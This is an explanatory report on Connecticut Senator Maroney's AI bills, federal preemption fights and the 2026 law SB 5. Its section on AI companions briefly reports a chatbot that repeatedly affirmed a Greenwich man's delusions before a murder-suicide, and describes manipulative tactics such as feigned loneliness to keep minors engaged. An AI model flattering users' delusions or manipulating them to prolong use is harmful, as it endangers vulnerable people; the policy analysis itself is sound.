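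The forum does much of what the working group did, and Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* said it would offer legislators "a fresh start". But it is a separate body, and Kshirsagar's announcement doesn't describe it as a successor or give Maroney a role in it. Maroney is vice chair of the AI, cybersecurity and privacy task force at the National Conference of State Legislatures, according to Pluribus News' *Q&A*.

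### Maroney's case for state law

Maroney argues that waiting for Congress would mean years without rules. The last major federal privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, dates from 1998, before social media and the iPhone. He told Chilson and colleagues that everyone agrees children need more protection, but only states have acted. The open letter similarly points out that the United States is one of the few G20 countries without a comprehensive privacy law.

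Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute and appeared on the podcast with him, disagreed that this meant Congress had failed. He said that Congress had held many hearings on AI and that it acted when members agreed on a problem, as with the Take It Down Act of May 2025 on nonconsensual intimate images. In his view, declining to legislate is also a democratic decision. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and one of the hosts, pointed out that Congress had not preempted state laws either. If inaction counts as a decision, Congress has also decided to let states regulate, so Chilson's argument does little to support preemption.

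Maroney's second argument is that people will use AI more if they know someone has tested it. He doesn't expect Connecticut to produce the next OpenAI or Google, but he thinks the state will benefit if its hospitals, insurers and defense manufacturers use AI well. He describes his approach with a phrase from the basketball coach John Wooden, "hurry up, but don't rush". The open letter cited a Pew survey in which 52 percent of people felt more concerned than excited about AI and 10 percent felt more excited than concerned.

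The survey shows that people are uneasy about AI, but not that their unease keeps them from using it or that state laws would reassure them. The argument also fits poorly with the discrimination rules in SB 2. A job applicant doesn't choose whether an employer uses AI to rank her résumé, so her distrust may not slow adoption. The reason to protect her is fairness, whether or not protection increases the use of AI. Trust matters more when people have a choice, such as whether to use a medical chatbot.

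He also says that states can learn from one another. Utah's experience with its regulatory sandbox led to a law on mental health chatbots. Texas created its own sandbox, and Delaware began planning one for AI agents. California passed a law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and New York then amended its RAISE Act into a law Maroney considered "substantially similar". A single federal law passed in 2023 could not have drawn on these developments.

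On the podcast, Maroney compared AI regulation to the history of surgery. He said surgeons adopted anesthesia faster than cleanliness because they could see a patient in pain, while infections killed people after they had gone home. He thought elected officials were responding to visible cases, such as suicides linked to chatbots. Discrimination is harder to see because rejected applicants seldom know how a system scored them. This may help explain why the discrimination provisions kept failing.

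### Small firms and the record of coordination

Youngkin's objection about small firms combines two problems, the number of different laws and the cost of obeying any one of them. Coordination can help with the first, because if every state passed the same bill, a company that sold hiring software nationwide could write one set of documents instead of fifty. But identical laws elsewhere would not have saved much for a company with 30 employees, all in Virginia, which would mainly have had to worry about Virginia's law. It needed an exemption or simpler duties, which Maroney's 2024 bill had offered to some small businesses.

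The burden so far is also smaller than the number of state AI laws suggests. According to the open letter, 31 states enacted AI legislation or resolutions in 2024, but many of these measures set up task forces, restricted deepfakes or funded state programs, and cost an ordinary employer little or nothing. Of the laws it listed, the letter described only Colorado's as comprehensive.

Coordination did not lead states to adopt the same law on high-risk AI, either. Connecticut's SB 2 failed twice, Youngkin vetoed Virginia's bill, Texas shifted its focus mostly to government use of AI, and Colorado replaced the one comprehensive act that had passed. Members also sponsored very different bills. Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Zolnikov of Montana both signed the open letter, but Bores sponsored the RAISE Act and Zolnikov sponsored an act establishing a "right to compute".

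Maroney had offered coordination as the answer to the regulatory patchwork, and by that measure it achieved little. Seewald (2026) reports in *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models* that a freshman Democrat's AI bills in New Jersey still met warnings about costs and a patchwork in October 2026. Maroney could reply that the group only meant to share ideas and definitions for legislators to adapt to their own states, which is a fair description of its rules.

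### The moratorium and the executive order, 2025

In May 2025, the U.S. House included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in its budget bill, the first serious attempt at preemption. In Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Trump’s Push to Ban State Level AI Regulation* (2025), Maroney said the moratorium would take away states' ability to protect children online, fight deepfake pornography, regulate self-driving cars and uphold their privacy laws. "In New England, we value local control," he added.

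His description fit the House's version better than the one the Senate was considering by then. Chilson said senators had turned the provision mostly into a condition on federal spending, so a state might have been able to keep its laws by giving up the money. After a last-minute deal fell apart, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to strike the moratorium.

That day, in the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025), Maroney compared state AI laws to "a neighborhood watch for computer programs" and said that families deserved better than to wait a decade. He also said that states now needed to show they could balance innovation with safety, which Connecticut had not yet done.

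Supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defense bill in November and failed again. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" ones.

Maroney called the order "a major step in the wrong direction" the next day, in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney, Looney & Duff Oppose Trump Executive Order* (2025). He said that with "gridlock in DC" states had been the only ones to defend residents from the harms of social media, and that the order would stop them from doing the same for AI. That overstates what the order could do by itself. As Bob Duff, the state Senate's majority leader, said in the same release, "Executive orders are not law." The administration could sue a state or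 withhold money, but the state's law would stay in force unless a court blocked it or the legislature changed it.

Later that month Maroney said the order seemed to make an exception for child protection, although he found it "a little confusing". He expected more states to pass chatbot laws as a result. The threat of preemption could therefore influence which bills legislators wrote even if the order did not survive in court.

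### Where preemption stood in December 2026

No federal statute had preempted state AI laws in general by early December 2026, though the administration had continued to press for one. In March the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement. The FTC's theory is that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on the question as something to watch for.

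The leading bill in Congress is narrower. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

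Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would not affect state rules for deployers, protections for minors or laws that apply to everyone, such as civil rights law. In the hiring example, Connecticut could still regulate the retailer that uses a program to rank applicants. The state's power over the vendor would be less certain and might depend on how broadly courts read the three restricted areas.

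On November 19 Trahan proposed what she called "floor preemption", which went further in the states' favor. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep any rules that protected people more. This would meet much of Maroney's objection, since states could still act when Congress did not. It would do less for companies that want one set of national rules, and someone would have to decide whether a given state law was more protective.

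Democrats will control the House from January 2027. Senate Democrats were debating in November how to establish AI guardrails quickly in the new Congress, according to the Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

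## The narrower law of 2026 and what Maroney seeks next

The Connecticut Senate passed Maroney's narrower bill, SB 5, on April 21, 2026, by 32 votes to 4, the same count as for SB 2 a year earlier. The House, which had not voted on SB 2, approved SB 5 by 131 to 17 on May 1. It voted this time because Governor Lamont had made a deal with Maroney.

### How the bill passed

Attorney General William Tong, whose office would enforce most of the new rules, appeared with Maroney at a press conference early in the session. CT Mirror reported that Tong supported many of the ideas in SB 5 and in SB 4, a companion privacy bill. Maroney also added parts of two of Governor Lamont's 2026 bills to SB 5, HB 5037 on minors and social media and SB 86. This gave Lamont rules for minors and a step toward the regulatory sandbox he had wanted in 2025.

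Maroney's amendment replaced the bill's whole text on the day of the Senate vote. The earlier version would have created an AI Policy Office and barred the use of AI to weaken union contracts, according to the bill history for the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). Its "safe harbor" would have given companies some legal protection if they followed approved guidelines, as the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026) explained. The amendment removed all three provisions, so unions and businesses each lost a proposed protection.

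The bill's weakness only partly explains why Lamont agreed to it. The Senate had already removed the discrimination duties from SB 2 in May 2025, and he still threatened a veto. SB 5 was even narrower, covering AI decisions only in employment, but it also contained policies that he would have had to veto along with Maroney's. In 2025 he had wanted Congress or many states to act together. In the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), he said it was "time for the states to take action." He was talking about tools for parents, which President Trump's executive order on state AI laws had seemed to leave alone.

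Lamont signed SB 5 as Public Act 26-15 on May 27, according to the act and the Connecticut General Assembly's bill history. Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* dates the signing to May 29, and the governor's office announced it on June 2.

He also signed SB 4. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, it creates a registry of data brokers and a way for residents to have their data deleted, regulates prices set with personal data, and covers genetic tests sold directly to consumers.

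### What the law requires

| Date | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2026 | Sellers of AI subscriptions | Disclose usage limits and other key terms |
| October 1, 2026 | Makers of image, audio and video generators with over a million monthly users | Embed data showing that AI made or altered the content |
| October 1, 2026 | Employers that file federal mass layoff notices with the state | Disclose whether AI or another technological change was a cause |
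| October 1, 2026 | Frontier developers | Protect employees who report serious dangers |
| December 31, 2026 | Board of Regents for Higher Education | Establish the Connecticut AI Academy |
| January 1, 2027 | Operators of AI companions | Respond to signs of suicide risk and protect minors |
| October 1, 2027 | Employers and their software vendors | Tell applicants and employees about AI in employment decisions |
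| January 1, 2028 | Social media companies | Restrict personalized feeds for minors |
| January 1, 2028 | Economic development commissioner | Recommend legislation for a regulatory sandbox |

The governor's office said that the act "establishes" a sandbox, but the act only orders a plan for one.

An AI companion is a chatbot that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. The act excludes customer service bots, many voice assistants and narrow tools that aren't mainly for mental health. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers past conversations could qualify. Operators of AI companions must use "evidence-based methods" to detect clear signs of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence and refer the user to help, such as the 988 crisis line. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. If users could mistake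 it for a person, the operator must display a permanent notice or remind them every three hours, or every hour if they are under 18.

If the operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must also guard against romantic exchanges and tricks to prolong use, such as feigned loneliness when the child tries to leave.

Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Passage of Bill to Protect Residents from AI Harms* (2026) supports these rules by citing a man in Greenwich who killed his mother and himself after a chatbot repeatedly affirmed his delusions. The new protocol might not have helped, because it depends on a user clearly expressing a risk of suicide or violence, and a man who only describes a conspiracy against him may never do that.

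The social media rules require a parent's consent before a minor can use a feed based on personal data. By default, minors get one hour a day of such feeds and no notifications about them between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. Companies must use reasonable methods to determine a user's age, and must presume the user is an adult if those methods are inconclusive. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that courts have blocked a similar one-hour limit in Virginia and social media warnings in Colorado. Connecticut's law has both, so the provisions closest to Lamont's bill may be the hardest to defend in court.

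The act expands the 2023 rules for state agencies. Since October 2026, an agency that buys an AI product has had to complete an impact assessment and publish it at least 60 days before using the product. The next inventory of the state's AI systems must list each system's known risks and the date of its last assessment. The new rules exempt data analytics tools in which AI is "incidental and not determinative", and agencies might use that exemption for software that rates payers or checks for fraud.

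The AI Academy will offer the public online courses, including some for teachers and small businesses, and the Labor Department must tell everyone who claims unemployment benefits about the academy. In a pilot program from July 2027 to June 2030, up to five independent organizations will check AI models against safety standards. A company whose model passes could use the result as evidence if someone sues over an injury or property damage, but not if the attorney general sues.

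### A hiring company under SB 5

The retailer with 400 employees still uses a program that scores résumés and passes only the top twenty to a recruiter. SB 5 covers a program if its output is a substantial factor in an employment decision, meaning it "meaningfully alters the outcome". The recruiter never sees an applicant ranked twenty-first, so the program should be covered. The retailer would be more likely to avoid the rules if the recruiter read every résumé and the score rarely changed the result. The amended SB 2 of 2025 had a broader definition.

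If the vendor sold or marketed the program for employment decisions, it must give the retailer the information needed to write the notices. The two companies can also agree that the vendor will handle the notices.

Before deciding, the retailer must tell the applicant in writing that it uses the program, what the program is called and what it is for. The notice must also list the kinds of personal data the program will analyze, where the data came from and how the program will assess them. If she deals directly with the program, for instance in an automated interview, the retailer must tell her that she is doing so unless it is obvious. The retailer may withhold trade secrets, but it must say that it is withholding them and on what basis.

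If the retailer then rejects her, the act doesn't entitle her to an explanation, a chance to correct her data or a review by a person. Even the weakened SB 2 of 2025 included the first two. The act also doesn't require the retailer to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, audit the program for bias or complete an impact assessment.

Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) told companies that they must implement "governance programs, risk assessments", but the act requires neither of private employers. Holland & Knight described this correctly, and the Future of Privacy Forum called the employment rules "a heads-up, not an audit or assessment".

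Accounts of the start date also differ. The employment sections took effect on October 1, 2026, but the notice duties apply only to programs that companies deploy on or after October 1, 2027. The act defines "deploy" as putting a program into use, so a retailer that started using one in September 2027 might argue that it never has to send notices. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. For violations through December 31, 2027, which covers only the first three months, the attorney general may first give a company 60 days to fix the problem.

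### The change to discrimination law

One protection for applicants has been in force since October 1, 2026. An employer accused of discrimination cannot defend itself by pointing to its use of an automated tool. The state's civil rights commission or a court may consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, the results, and how the employer responded.

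The first part probably changes little, because state law already held employers responsible for discriminatory decisions. It also applies only to complaints against employers, not to those under the separate provision on employment agencies. The second part could matter more. If the retailer tests its program and finds that it marks women down, it can fix the problem and show the commission that it did, but if it does nothing, the test becomes evidence against it.

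That partly answers the American Civil Liberties Union of Connecticut, which objected in 2025 that a company could find discrimination and ignore it. But the retailer doesn't have to test for discrimination, and it may skip testing to avoid finding any.

### Remaining objections

Several House Republicans supported SB 5 and said it addressed many of their worries about small businesses. The employment rules have no exemption for small employers, but a notice costs far less than an annual impact assessment, and a vendor can take over the work.

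Some legislators still thought the bill went too far. Representative Tina Courpas, a Greenwich Republican, said that Connecticut needed to compete with other states for companies. She has less to object to in SB 5 than in SB 2, since most of SB 5's new duties on employers are disclosure requirements. Bill Buckbee, a Republican from New Milford, said the effort to protect children felt "more like theater" because the state could do little to regulate the internet. He had a point about social media, where the law treats a minor who gets past the age check as an adult until the company learns otherwise. His objection is weaker for chatbots, because an operator can change how its own product responds to a suicidal user.

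Companies may also struggle to tell what some of the rules mean. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the act doesn't define "evidence-based methods" or "inappropriate emotional dependence". The act also doesn't authorize an agency to write rules on acceptable age checks.

On hiring, however, the law requires too little of employers. Maroney said when it passed the Senate that it would "ensure that employment decisions made using AI are fair and accurate", but it doesn't require employers to measure fairness or accuracy. The woman whose accurate résumé scores badly because the program scores men higher will at least know that a program ranked her, which many applicants don't know today. To prove discrimination, she would still need to learn how it treated other women, and the notice won't include that information.

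A job applicant also can't sue over a missing notice and would have to rely on the attorney general. The social media rules do allow private lawsuits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so a family could sue a platform over its feed.

### Frontier developers

SB 5 was Maroney's first enacted law to deal with catastrophic risks from AI, which it does only by protecting whistleblowers. It defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

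Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing such risks for reporting what they reasonably believe is a serious danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 1, 2027. The maximum fine of $1,000 per violation is negligible for a company of that size, but the attorney general can also ask a court to order it to comply.

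On July 8, Maroney and the Senate's two Democratic leaders, Martin Looney and Bob Duff, called for "stricter public safety requirements for AI developers" in 2027. They wanted Connecticut to follow New York, California and Illinois, whose governor had just signed a frontier AI law. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Sens. Looney, Duff, and Maroney Praise Illinois Passage of Tough A.I. Law* (2026) gives the Illinois threshold for property damage as $1 million, but the Illinois General Assembly's text sets it at $1 billion, the same as in SB 5. A $1 million threshold would have classed far smaller incidents involving a frontier model as catastrophic.

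California and New York require large developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois does too, and it was the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Connecticut could add these duties to the definitions it already has.

This would also fit Maroney's argument for coordination better than his hiring rules did. The three states use "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so a fourth similar law should cost developers little. For the same reason, it might add little protection beyond letting Connecticut's attorney general enforce it. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the state could also lose the power to impose these duties.

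### The working group and the 2027 session

SB 5 created another AI working group, which first met the week of August 31. The group's leaders are Maroney, Representative Roland Lemar and Vince Wilczynski of the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering. Its members agreed to sort the state's AI policies into things to start, stop and continue, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Connecticut’s AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026).

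The act requires the group to propose legislation on general-purpose AI models, the subject Maroney dropped from SB 2 in 2024. The group must also consider a special court for technology cases and who is liable when an AI agent acts for a small business. Six of its 16 voting seats go to companies that develop or use AI and their trade associations or related industries, two go to small businesses, and two go to labor unions. As in 2023, no seats are reserved for consumer or civil rights groups, but Maroney and Lemar each appoint one member of their choice.

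Democrats kept all 25 of their state Senate seats in the November 3 election, including Maroney's 14th District, and will hold at least 32 of the 36 seats, according to *Senate Democrats Win Largest CT Senate Majority Ever* (CT Capitol Dispatch, 2026). Stephen Harding and John Kissel, two of SB 2's Republican critics, lost. Tony Hwang retired, and a former Lamont communications director won his seat. Looney, an ally of Maroney, is also retiring.

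The larger majority may not help Maroney much. Democrats already had the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto before the election, according to seat counts in *Democrats on track for historic Connecticut Senate majority* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026). Yet the House had declined to vote on SB 2. Lamont won reelection in a landslide (Pazniokas, 2026, *CT Dems say blue wave presents opportunities — and challenges*), so Maroney will probably need his agreement again. The new session opens on January 6, 2027, and the working group's report is due on February 1.
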